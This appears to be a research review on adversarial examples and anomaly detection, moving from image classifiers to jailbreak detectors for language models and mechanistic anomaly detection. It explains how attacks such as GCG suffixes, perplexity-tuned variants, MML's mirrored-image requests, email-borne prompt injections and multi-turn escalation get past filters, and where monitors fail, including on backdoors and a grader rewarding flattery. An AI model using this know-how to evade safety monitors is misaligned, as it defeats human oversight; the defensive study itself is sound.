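They also attacked the classifier without leaving the manifold. A generative model turns a short code z into an image dec(z), and the attack changes the code instead of the pixels. It looks for the small change ζ that maximises

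the classifier's error on dec(z + ζ).

The resulting images differ in meaningful ways, such as a bolder stroke or a missing tail on an 8. An image counts as adversarial only if its original label is still correct. If the change turns a 5 into a 6, then "6" is the correct output. Adversarial images of this kind were much harder to find than ordinary ones.

Stutz and colleagues then trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. As the test error fell, attacks that stayed on the manifold succeeded less often, but ordinary attacks succeeded about as often as before. This supports the claim that errors on the manifold are generalization errors. It also suggests that more training data would help a classifier recognize the cat in an odd pose but do little to stop an ordinary attack.

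The evidence is weaker for photographs than for letters. Letters have blank backgrounds, so any attack that makes the background slightly grey moves the image off the manifold. Carlini and Wagner traced a detector's success on MNIST to the digits' blank backgrounds and found that the detector lost this advantage on CIFAR-10. Stutz and colleagues also tested photographs of faces, but their generative model was too crude to make most of its adversarial faces realistic. *GeoDetect* (2026) offers some support, reporting that the CLIP features of adversarial images had larger components in directions that clean images rarely use.

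Photographs also contain camera noise, which gives the manifold some thickness. Suppose the noise in a CIFAR-10-sized photograph has a standard deviation of 2 brightness levels. The photograph then lies about 2 × √3072 ≈ 111 levels from its noise-free version. An attack that moves it another 30 levels in a perpendicular direction increases that distance to √(111² + 30²) ≈ 115, the same as raising the noise from 2 levels to 2.07. A detector that measures only this distance could not distinguish the attack from slightly more camera noise. An attack that changes every value by 8 levels moves the photograph 443 levels, which would be easy to detect. This may partly explain why DeepFool, which makes very small changes, is so much harder to detect than PGD.

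### Why wrong answers are so close

Salvatore and colleagues also measured the region that a classifier assigns to a class. They adjusted random noise images until the classifier gave a chosen class, such as "cat", a probability above 90%. The resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions. The classifier's "cat" region therefore spans almost all the dimensions of pixel space and consists mostly of images that no person would call a cat.

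A region with so many dimensions is close to almost every point. In a simplified model where class regions are ellipsoids, the average squared distance from a random image to a region was about 500 when the region had few dimensions and about 50 when it had nearly all of them. For comparison, the average squared distance between two random images is 512. Across 18 real classifiers, those with lower-dimensional class regions were more robust to attack. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that an attacker can usually reach a wrong class's region by moving a short distance off the manifold.

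### Errors among perfectly typical inputs

In some problems, however, adversarial inputs lie on the manifold and have nothing unusual about them. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies an artificial task in which a classifier has to tell whether a point came from a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3, both in 500 dimensions. After training on 50 million points, a network made no errors on 20 million new ones.

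They then ran an attack that kept each point on its own sphere, and it still found errors. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error was 0.18, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

The explanation is that small regions of a high-dimensional sphere lie close to most of its points. The errors are as far as possible from everything else when they form a cap, which contains every point whose first coordinate exceeds some height h. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, that coordinate is roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. A cap that contains a share μ of the sphere therefore begins at about

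h = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹(q) is the value that a standard normal number falls below with probability q. A typical point has a first coordinate near 0, so it is about h away from the cap. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives h ≈ 0.10, and an error rate of one in 10 million gives h ≈ 0.23. Making errors 100,000 times rarer only slightly more than doubles their distance.

A simpler network shows how a classifier can be so accurate and still have errors nearby. It rotates the input and computes a weighted sum of its squared coordinates,

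α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²,

then answers "inner" if the sum is below 1. It is always right only if every weight lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 weights were outside this range, yet the network made no errors on 20 million random points. A random point spreads its length over all the coordinates, so the wrong weights average out. An attacker can move the length into coordinates with weights above 1. With 50 million training points, the network learned weights in the correct range and the errors disappeared.

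No density-based detector could help here, because the points on each sphere are uniformly distributed and even a perfect density model would give the errors the same score as every other point on that sphere. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that adversarial inputs in this task have no distinguishing feature. An attacker who searches the sphere finds the same errors that random sampling would eventually find, so adversarial and hard natural inputs are the same points.

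Photographs probably differ from the spheres. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with a 0.7% error rate, and the average distance to the nearest error was 1.3. They also constructed an imaginary set of errors that covered 1% of the digits at an average distance of 6.59, so the geometry of the digits does not force errors to be as close as the network's were. The theory text *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also says that the sphere result probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

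Stutz and colleagues' account seems closer to the truth for ordinary attacks on images, partly because natural images have low dimension. In 20 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of h ≈ 0.5, about five times that in 500 dimensions, and the attack on the spheres found no errors below 100 dimensions. But the spheres also show that an attack does not have to leave the manifold, and attackers can use image generators to stay near it in practice.

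### Adversarial images from generative models

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in many small steps. Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, add a push towards the wrong label after each step:

new image = denoised image + σ² s ∇ log p(wrong label | denoised image).

Here σ is the noise level, s sets the strength of the push, and ∇ gives the direction in which the classifier's probability for the wrong label rises fastest. The diffusion model keeps making the picture look more like a natural image of a cat, while the push makes the classifier more likely to label it "dog". The method made a ResNet-50 classifier output the chosen wrong label 97.6% of the time.

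Huang and Tang then tested a repair method called DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and uses a diffusion model to remove it. This should move the image back towards the manifold. On an Inception-v3 classifier, DiffPure lowered PGD's success rate from 94.2% to 43.0%, but ScoreAdv's only from 93.4% to 74.7%. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) also found that images from two other diffusion-based attacks withstood DiffPure better than ordinary perturbations did. The manifold account predicts these results, since generated images should already be closer to the manifold.

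A detector could still flag an image that a repair method fails to fix. Huang and Tang's main experiments test repair methods and hardened classifiers, so they do not show what share of the images a detector would flag at a 5% false-alarm rate. A detector based on a diffusion model's reconstruction error might struggle for the same reason as DiffPure, but that is an inference.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* that attacks made with generative models evade existing detectors. These attacks mostly change detailed or prominent parts of the picture and leave smooth backgrounds nearly untouched, so detectors have less stray noise to find. Of the four earlier detectors they compare, two reach an AUROC above 0.98 on an ordinary attack on ImageNet, but none was designed for diffusion-based attacks. Their own detector covers such attacks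 by training on artificial adversarial noise, so it is not unsupervised.

Wang and colleagues note that real and generated images also differ in their finest details. A detector could use this difference, but it would flag harmless generated images too, because it would detect how an image was made rather than whether it fools the classifier.

Attackers have reasons to stay near the data manifold even without a detector. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) argues that the off-manifold part of a change tends to exploit quirks of one classifier and fails on others, so its method suppresses that part to make attacks work on unknown classifiers. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) found that diffusion-altered X-rays reduced the AUROC of three disease classifiers more than FGSM, PGD or Carlini-Wagner did.

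### Different anomalies get the same scores

A detector's score may not show what kind of anomaly it has flagged. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) scored five kinds of anomaly with CIFAR-10 as the normal data: images altered with FGSM, mirrored images, images with a black patch, butterflies and handwritten digits. With ImageNet as the normal data, they used ImageNet-A, ImageNet-O, CIFAR-10 photographs, handwritten digits, and images with corruptions such as blur.

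On CIFAR-10, each kind of anomaly generally scored higher than the normal images, but the scores of the different kinds overlapped heavily. FGSM images and mirrored images both scored close to the normal images, even though FGSM is an attack and mirroring is harmless, since a mirrored cat is still a cat.

The table shows the average AUROC for separating anomalies from normal images, and how often a small network trained on labelled examples correctly classified the kind of anomaly. Guessing would be right about 20% of the time.

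| Score | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-10, kind named correctly | ImageNet, AUROC | ImageNet, kind named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.826 | 38% | 0.502 | 20% |
| Energy | 0.819 | 43% | 0.506 | 23% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 50% | 0.640 | 19% |
| All existing scores together | – | 71% | – | 34% |
| DISC | 0.826 | 71% | 0.740 | 62% |

DISC, Jaziri and colleagues' own method, adds noise to an image at several levels, removes it with a diffusion model, and compares the noisy and cleaned versions by pixel error, structure, texture and other measures. The result is a long list of numbers instead of a single score. The list helps a great deal in naming the kind of anomaly on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 combining the existing scores works just as well. This accuracy also requires labelled examples of each kind of anomaly, which an operator facing a new attack would not have.

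Jaziri and colleagues also prove that any single score has blind spots. Suppose normal data consist of four equally common images. A and B both have a score of 1, while C and D both have a score of 2. Now consider two other sources of images:

| Source | A (score 1) | B (score 1) | C (score 2) | D (score 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal data | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Source 1 | 40% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
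| Source 2 | 10% | 40% | 10% | 40% |

All three sources produce each score half the time. Any rule based on the score alone therefore flags the same share of images from each source, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. It cannot distinguish the two new sources from normal data or from each other, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. The general proof constructs such sources for any score that different inputs can share, by moving probability between inputs with equal scores.

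The new sources in the proof contain only images that also occur in the normal data, though in different proportions, so the proof does not show that attacks or new classes fall into a blind spot. The argument also applies to DISC, because different images can share the same list of measurements. A longer list makes the blind spots smaller but does not remove them.

### Can one score catch both?

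If one score is high for both adversarial and hard natural inputs, an operator may not need to know which kind an input is. A direct test would run one unsupervised detector on both kinds with the same classifier and false-alarm rate. Jaziri and colleagues ran a similar test, but their adversarial images come from CIFAR-10 and their hard natural images from ImageNet, and they report AUROC instead of detection rates at a shared threshold.

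Combining their ImageNet-A results with those of Lorenz and colleagues on attacked ImageNet images gives a rough comparison. The table shows AUROC.

| Detector | PGD | DeepFool | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.9995 | 0.492 | 0.475 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.041 | 0.608 | 0.570 |
| Energy | 0.001 | 0.638 | 0.592 |

All three detectors perform about as poorly on DeepFool images as on hard natural ones, but their results on PGD images are very different. This may be because DeepFool images and many natural errors lie close to the boundary between two classes, while PGD images do not. The studies used different setups, and Jaziri and colleagues shrank the ImageNet images to 64 by 64 pixels, so the close match between the last two columns may be partly a coincidence.

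No score in the table does well on all three kinds of input. Mahalanobis distance is much better than softmax confidence at detecting PGD inputs, but softmax confidence is better at predicting natural errors on ordinary test sets, so there is a practical reason to use both.

### Two scores, two thresholds

In symbols, the two-score system of Li and colleagues accepts an answer only if

s_OOD ≥ τ_OOD and s_ID ≥ τ_ID.

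Here s_OOD is the score for the input, s_ID is the score for the label, and each τ is a threshold. An operator can set both thresholds from normal data alone. If each rejects 2.5% of normal inputs, together they reject at most 5%.

To evaluate such systems, Li and colleagues define a measure called DS-F1, where DS stands for "double scoring". Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and any answer to an OOD input counts as wrong. Recall is the number of correct accepted answers divided by the number of all normal inputs. DS-F1 is the highest value of their harmonic mean over all pairs of thresholds:

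DS-F1 = max over τ_OOD, τ_ID of 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a test has 100 normal and 100 OOD images, and the system accepts 90 of them. Of those 90, 70 are normal images classified correctly, 5 are normal images classified incorrectly and 15 are OOD. The precision is then 70/90, the recall is 70/100 and the F1 is 0.74. An imperfect classifier cannot reach 1, because its errors always lower recall. Li and colleagues' CIFAR-100 classifier has 77.3% accuracy, so even perfect scores would give a DS-F1 of only 0.87.

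They used softmax confidence for s_ID and tried many OOD scores for s_OOD. The table gives DS-F1 multiplied by 100. The near and far tests contain different mixes of images, so the useful comparison is across the columns within each row.

| Normal data and type of OOD input | Confidence alone | With the best OOD score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, near | 67.42 | 67.67 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 57.03 | 59.16 | 2.13 |
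| ImageNet, near | 70.55 | 70.70 | 0.15 |
| ImageNet, far | 79.05 | 79.60 | 0.55 |

The OOD scores help more with far inputs than with near ones, where they add almost nothing. The gains look larger on a two-score version of AURC. On ImageNet, the best OOD score lowers that measure by 21% for far inputs, from 98 to 77 errors per 1,000 accepted answers, and by 6% for near ones.

These figures favour the two-score system. DS-F1 cannot be lower than the F1 of either score alone, because the search can set one threshold to accept everything. The search also picks the best thresholds using the test data, and Li and colleagues tuned the detectors' settings on OOD examples. A gain of 0.15 or 0.25 points could therefore mean very little.

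In a fairer experiment, they kept CIFAR-100 as the normal data, chose the thresholds using CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, and then tested the system on handwritten digits. Confidence alone scored 24.4, the OOD score ReAct alone scored 24.9, and the two together still did best, at 26.0. With thresholds chosen on the digits themselves, the pair would have scored 31.9, so not knowing the anomalies in advance lowered the result by 5.9 points, much more than the 1.1 points gained by adding confidence to ReAct.

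None of the OOD datasets in these tests contains adversarial inputs. Using Mahalanobis distance as the OOD score should help against static attacks such as PGD, while a confidence threshold catches many of the natural errors. An adaptive attacker could search for an input that passes both thresholds, much as the attack on TriScore evaded three signals at once.

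## Do these detectors work on the inputs of language models?

Detectors catch some attacks on language models very well, especially those that contain garbled text. They also tend to flag harmless text that is unlike their training data, and their performance varies a good deal across tasks and models.

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what comes next. Developers train chatbots built on these models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input written to get around this training, so it is the counterpart of an adversarial image.

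Normal inputs are much more varied for a chatbot than for a cat-and-dog classifier. People ask about recipes, tax law and computer code in dozens of languages, so a strange prompt is often just an uncommon question. Harmful requests can also look ordinary. "How do I get into my email account?" and "How do I get into my sister's email account?" differ by one word, so a detector that measures how unusual the wording is is unlikely to separate them.

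### Text classifiers

Text classifiers are the closest equivalent to image classifiers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tested BART, a language model trained on sentence pairs from Multi-NLI to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The model correctly classifies 96.3% of normal test pairs. The out-of-distribution pairs came from SNLI, which uses sentences from image captions, and QNLI, which uses questions about Wikipedia articles.

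With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal pairs, four scores based on the classifier's outputs, including softmax confidence and energy, accepted 95% to 96% of the SNLI pairs, which is no better than guessing. The paper's table shows that they accepted 83% to 88% of the QNLI pairs. However, its main text gives a figure above 92%.

The SNLI result is less damaging than it looks. SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so this is a covariate shift, and the classifier may label many of the captions correctly. The QNLI result is a clearer failure because the task is different. QNLI tests whether a sentence contains the answer to a query.

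These tests left out feature-based scores, which may do better on text. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites work in which Mahalanobis distance gave the best results at the time for detecting user requests outside a fixed list of intents. Two benchmarks also support using features from a large pretrained model. *NLP-ADBench* compared 19 methods on eight datasets and found that standard detectors applied to such features consistently beat detectors built for text, though no method was best on every dataset. In *Text-ADBench* (2025), results depended largely on feature quality, and deep-learning detectors did no better than simple ones such as nearest neighbours.

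### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter is a density-based detector for text. A language model already assigns a probability to each token given the earlier ones, much as PixelCNN does for pixel values. The perplexity of a prompt with n tokens is

exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)).

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens keeps prompts from getting a high perplexity just because they are long. The filter flags any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold.

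*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested a perplexity filter against GCG, an attack that adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and keeps changing them until the model stops refusing. The search doesn't favour readable text, so the string is usually gibberish with a very high perplexity.

A long prompt can hide a garbled string from a filter that measures the perplexity of the whole prompt. If 180 ordinary tokens have a perplexity of 20 and 20 garbled tokens have a perplexity of 5,000, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 35. A windowed filter computes perplexity separately for short stretches of the prompt, so the garbled part stands out.

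The windowed filter also did better against attacks designed to evade it. The researchers added perplexity to GCG's objective, so that it searched for strings that were both effective and probable. With a weight of 0.1 on perplexity, these attacks almost always got past the plain filter, but only 20% got past the windowed one. A higher weight made the attacks ineffective. It seems to be hard to optimize for both goals at once with GCG.

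But the filters also flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts, on average over the models tested.

Other attacks produce readable text from the start. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) studied attacks that hide instructions in an email that Google's Gemini model reads while doing a task for a user. A perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack called Beam Search, which produces unreadable strings, but poorly against Actor Critic, which produces readable ones. The paper also warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity and could cause many false alarms.

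Perplexity measures how predictable text is, so a fluent request for help with a burglary can have lower perplexity than a harmless page of algebra. Pixel densities have a similar weakness, because they are higher for smooth images whatever the images show.

### Detectors fitted to safe prompts

A representation-based detector can use the language model's own activations. Most such detectors take them at the last token of the prompt, when the model has processed the whole request, so the system can stop a harmful answer before it starts.

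*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) describes an early attempt at the AI company Anthropic. In 2022, Bai and colleagues used a simplified form of relative Mahalanobis distance to reject harmful or unusual requests. Detection became easier as the models grew larger, but a high score doesn't distinguish dangerous requests from merely odd ones.

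*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) fitted Mahalanobis distance to 414 harmless prompts, using activations from a middle layer of LLaVA, a language model that takes images as well as text. The detector separated other harmless prompts from three collections of attacks with an AUROC of 0.994. However, the harmless test prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts and the attacks came from elsewhere, so the AUROC could reflect differences between datasets rather than between harmless prompts and attacks.

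The paper then tested JailDAM, an earlier detector based on an autoencoder fitted to safe inputs, with harmless prompts from new sources, such as questions about medical scans. Adding these prompts lowered JailDAM's AUROC from 0.913 to 0.706. It still caught about 95% of the attacks, but it also flagged many of the unfamiliar harmless prompts, so the share of its flags that were correct fell from 95% to 57%.

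### Comparing safe and harmful prompts

The same paper proposes a contrastive score that compares a prompt with examples of both kinds:

distance to the nearest safe cluster − distance to the nearest harmful cluster.

A question about a medical scan may be far from the safe examples, but it is probably just as far from the harmful ones, so its score stays low. The score approximates the log of the density ratio described earlier, which gives the best possible test. Computing the score requires harmful examples, so the detector is no longer unsupervised.

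A small network compresses the activations from about 4,000 numbers to 256 before distances are measured, and it separates safe prompts from harmful ones as it does so. The researchers tested the detectors on a mixture of datasets that included a type of attack missing from the training data. The table's results for the contrastive detectors are averages over 20 runs.

| Detector | Uses harmful examples | AUROC | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
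|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | No | 0.789 | 71% | 27% |
| JailDAM with a second autoencoder for harmful prompts | Yes | 0.915 | 93% | 24% |
| Contrastive nearest neighbours, LLaVA | Yes | 0.977 | 94% | 10% |
| Contrastive Mahalanobis, LLaVA | Yes | 0.986 | 97% | 15% |
| Contrastive Mahalanobis, Qwen2.5-VL | Yes | 0.981 | 98% | 24% |

Harmful examples help a great deal, but the false-alarm rates are still far too high for a chatbot whose users are mostly harmless. The researchers chose thresholds that balanced false alarms against missed harmful prompts on a test with equal numbers of safe and harmful prompts. They note that an operator could keep false alarms below 1% with a stricter threshold, which would also lower the detection rate.

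The contrastive detectors also failed on conversations that begin innocently and become harmful over several turns. They improved dramatically when the researchers added five to ten examples of such conversations to the training data. An operator could therefore adapt quickly to a new attack, but only after seeing it.

Subtracting the distances also discards how far a prompt is from both clusters. A prompt at distances of 3 and 2 gets the same score as one at distances of 30 and 29, although the second resembles nothing in the training data. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a filter for text prompts, instead uses the smaller of the two Mahalanobis distances and flags a prompt as OOD if it is far from both safe and unsafe examples.

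### Learning from harmful prompts without learning from attacks

Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, use harmful examples in only one part of their detector. They build it in three steps:

1. At each layer of the model, train a linear classifier on 100 safe and 100 plainly harmful prompts to estimate the probability that a prompt is unsafe.
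2. Keep the layers where this classifier is at least 90% accurate, and list their probabilities for each prompt.
3. Train an autoencoder on the lists from 320 safe prompts, and use its reconstruction error as the anomaly score.

The training data contain no jailbreaks, and the autoencoder is fitted only to safe prompts. However, the first step relies on labelled harmful requests. The method works because a jailbreak that causes the wrong final output still leaves traces in the model's earlier layers. On average, jailbreaks had unsafe probabilities between those of safe prompts and plainly harmful ones.

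Liang and colleagues tested the detector on six attacks. The table gives its average results and those for MML, the hardest attack for it.

| Model | Average AUROC | Average detection rate at 1% false alarms | AUROC on MML | Detection rate on MML at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.982 | 49% | 0.965 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.984 | 76% | 0.925 | 0% |
| CogVLM | 0.970 | 72% | 0.880 | 0% |

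MML hides a harmful request by showing its text mirrored in an image, along with a scrambled list of its words, and asks the model to reconstruct the request. A detector can have an AUROC of 0.965 and a detection rate of zero. If every MML prompt scored higher than 96.5% of safe prompts and lower than the rest, the AUROC would be exactly 0.965, but a threshold that only 1% of safe prompts exceed would miss every MML prompt. One of the safe prompts that scored higher than an MML attack asked for Python code to reproduce a figure.

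The detector handled unfamiliar topics better than JailDAM did. On LLaVA, questions about art, computer science and mathematics had average anomaly scores of 0.03, 0.10 and 0.11, compared with 0.10 for the usual safe test prompts and between 0.48 and 0.90 for the attacks. This is probably because the layer classifiers discard most information about a prompt's topic. Performance fell sharply when Liang and colleagues gave the autoencoder raw activations instead. The averages do not establish the false-alarm rate on these topics, because a few prompts could still have scored high.

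None of the six attacks was designed to evade this detector, and re-evaluations have generally found that such defences work less well against attackers who know about them.

Newer detectors also track how a prompt's activations change across layers. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) ranks safe and harmful reference prompts by their distance from a new prompt at each layer. Jailbreaks tended to start closer to the harmful prompts and move towards the safe ones in deeper layers, so a detector that used only the deepest layers could miss them. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much the activations change from each layer to the next and compares this with the changes on normal prompts. Its targets include backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off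 by a particular trigger. The strongest signal came from the middle layers of Llama-3 but the late layers of Gemma-2, so the method monitors all layers.

### Unusual reasons for an output

A model can also give an ordinary answer to an ordinary prompt for an unusual reason. For example, a model that grades essays might normally reward good arguments but give one essay a high mark because it flatters the grader. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2022, tries to flag such cases. The detector records what happens inside the model on trusted examples, then flags outputs that the model seems to have produced in a different way. Its designers do not need to know in advance what that way is.

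EleutherAI, a language model research group, tested anomaly detection on "quirky" models. The researchers trained a model to answer questions as accurately as possible when the prompt began with "Alice", and to use an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob". Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer.

The detectors were fitted only to easy questions with Alice's name, then tested on hard questions with either name. In one task, the model judged whether a city's population exceeded some number, and smaller cities counted as harder. A detector that responded only to difficulty would score hard Alice and hard Bob prompts alike, for an AUROC of 0.5. The average AUROC was 0.95, and it was close to 0.99 on tasks where the model had learned the two behaviours well.

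A detector could succeed on this test just by detecting that "Alice" was missing, so the group created 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names and used different ones for fitting and testing the detectors. With these names, the average AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B was 0.871 in EleutherAI's first report and 0.816 in the later paper by Johnston and colleagues. On the more capable Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.741.

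The averages conceal large differences between tasks. The table shows the average AUROC over all the detectors and the AUROC of the best one.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

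Detection worked well on arithmetic for both models. On city populations, it worked for Mistral but was close to guessing for Llama, even though Llama had learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name. In a task with science questions, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. Mistral's average AUROC on this task was 0.524, perhaps because this change in the normal data obscured the effect of the name.

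Results depended mainly on how far apart the activations for Alice and Bob prompts were, relative to their overall spread. Llama's were closer together. Changing the anomaly score made little difference, since the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance and a nearest-neighbour method had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers. Detectors that could also learn from the unlabelled test prompts did somewhat better, and the best had an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama.

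### Did the detectors mistake difficulty for anomaly?

The high AUROC scores show that the detectors could often pick up the effect of the name even on hard questions. But these scores compare hard questions only with other hard questions, so we can't tell from them whether the detectors would also flag hard but normal questions.

Suppose difficulty moves the activations by 6 standard deviations in one direction and Bob's name moves them by 4 in another. Ignoring random variation, the squared Mahalanobis distance is 36 for a hard Alice prompt and 36 + 16 = 52 for a hard Bob prompt. The AUROC for separating the two would be perfect, but a threshold set on easy Alice prompts would flag both.

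Something similar may have happened with city populations. In a middle layer of Mistral, EleutherAI found that normal and anomalous prompts separated along one main direction, and easy and hard prompts along another. As with images, a designer with only normal examples would not know which direction to ignore.

The detectors also did more than predict wrong answers. On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.828 on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer, and 0.790 where their answers differed. The distance depended more on how the model reached its answer, or perhaps on the kind of name in the prompt, than on whether the answer was wrong.

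### Measuring what influenced the answer

Activations may contain a lot of information that doesn't affect the answer. Johnston and colleagues therefore also tried attribution patching, which estimates how much each part of the model influenced the output. For each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, it estimates how the gap between the "Yes" and "No" scores would change if the head's activation were replaced by its average. The detector then looks for unusual patterns in these estimates.

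Using these estimates comes closer to the original idea of detecting unusual reasons, but it did not work better overall. With the nearest-neighbour method, the estimates gave an average AUROC of 0.850 on Mistral and 0.730 on Llama, compared with 0.846 and 0.762 for activations. They sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations failed completely, but combining the two did not improve results.

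EleutherAI also tried both approaches on adversarial images. Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of about 0.8 on an ordinary image classifier, depending on the layer, but did no better than chance on a classifier trained to resist attacks. Attribution patching did slightly better than chance on the resistant one.

After the experiments on Llama, EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice but that these methods do not reliably detect, and it gave the work lower priority.
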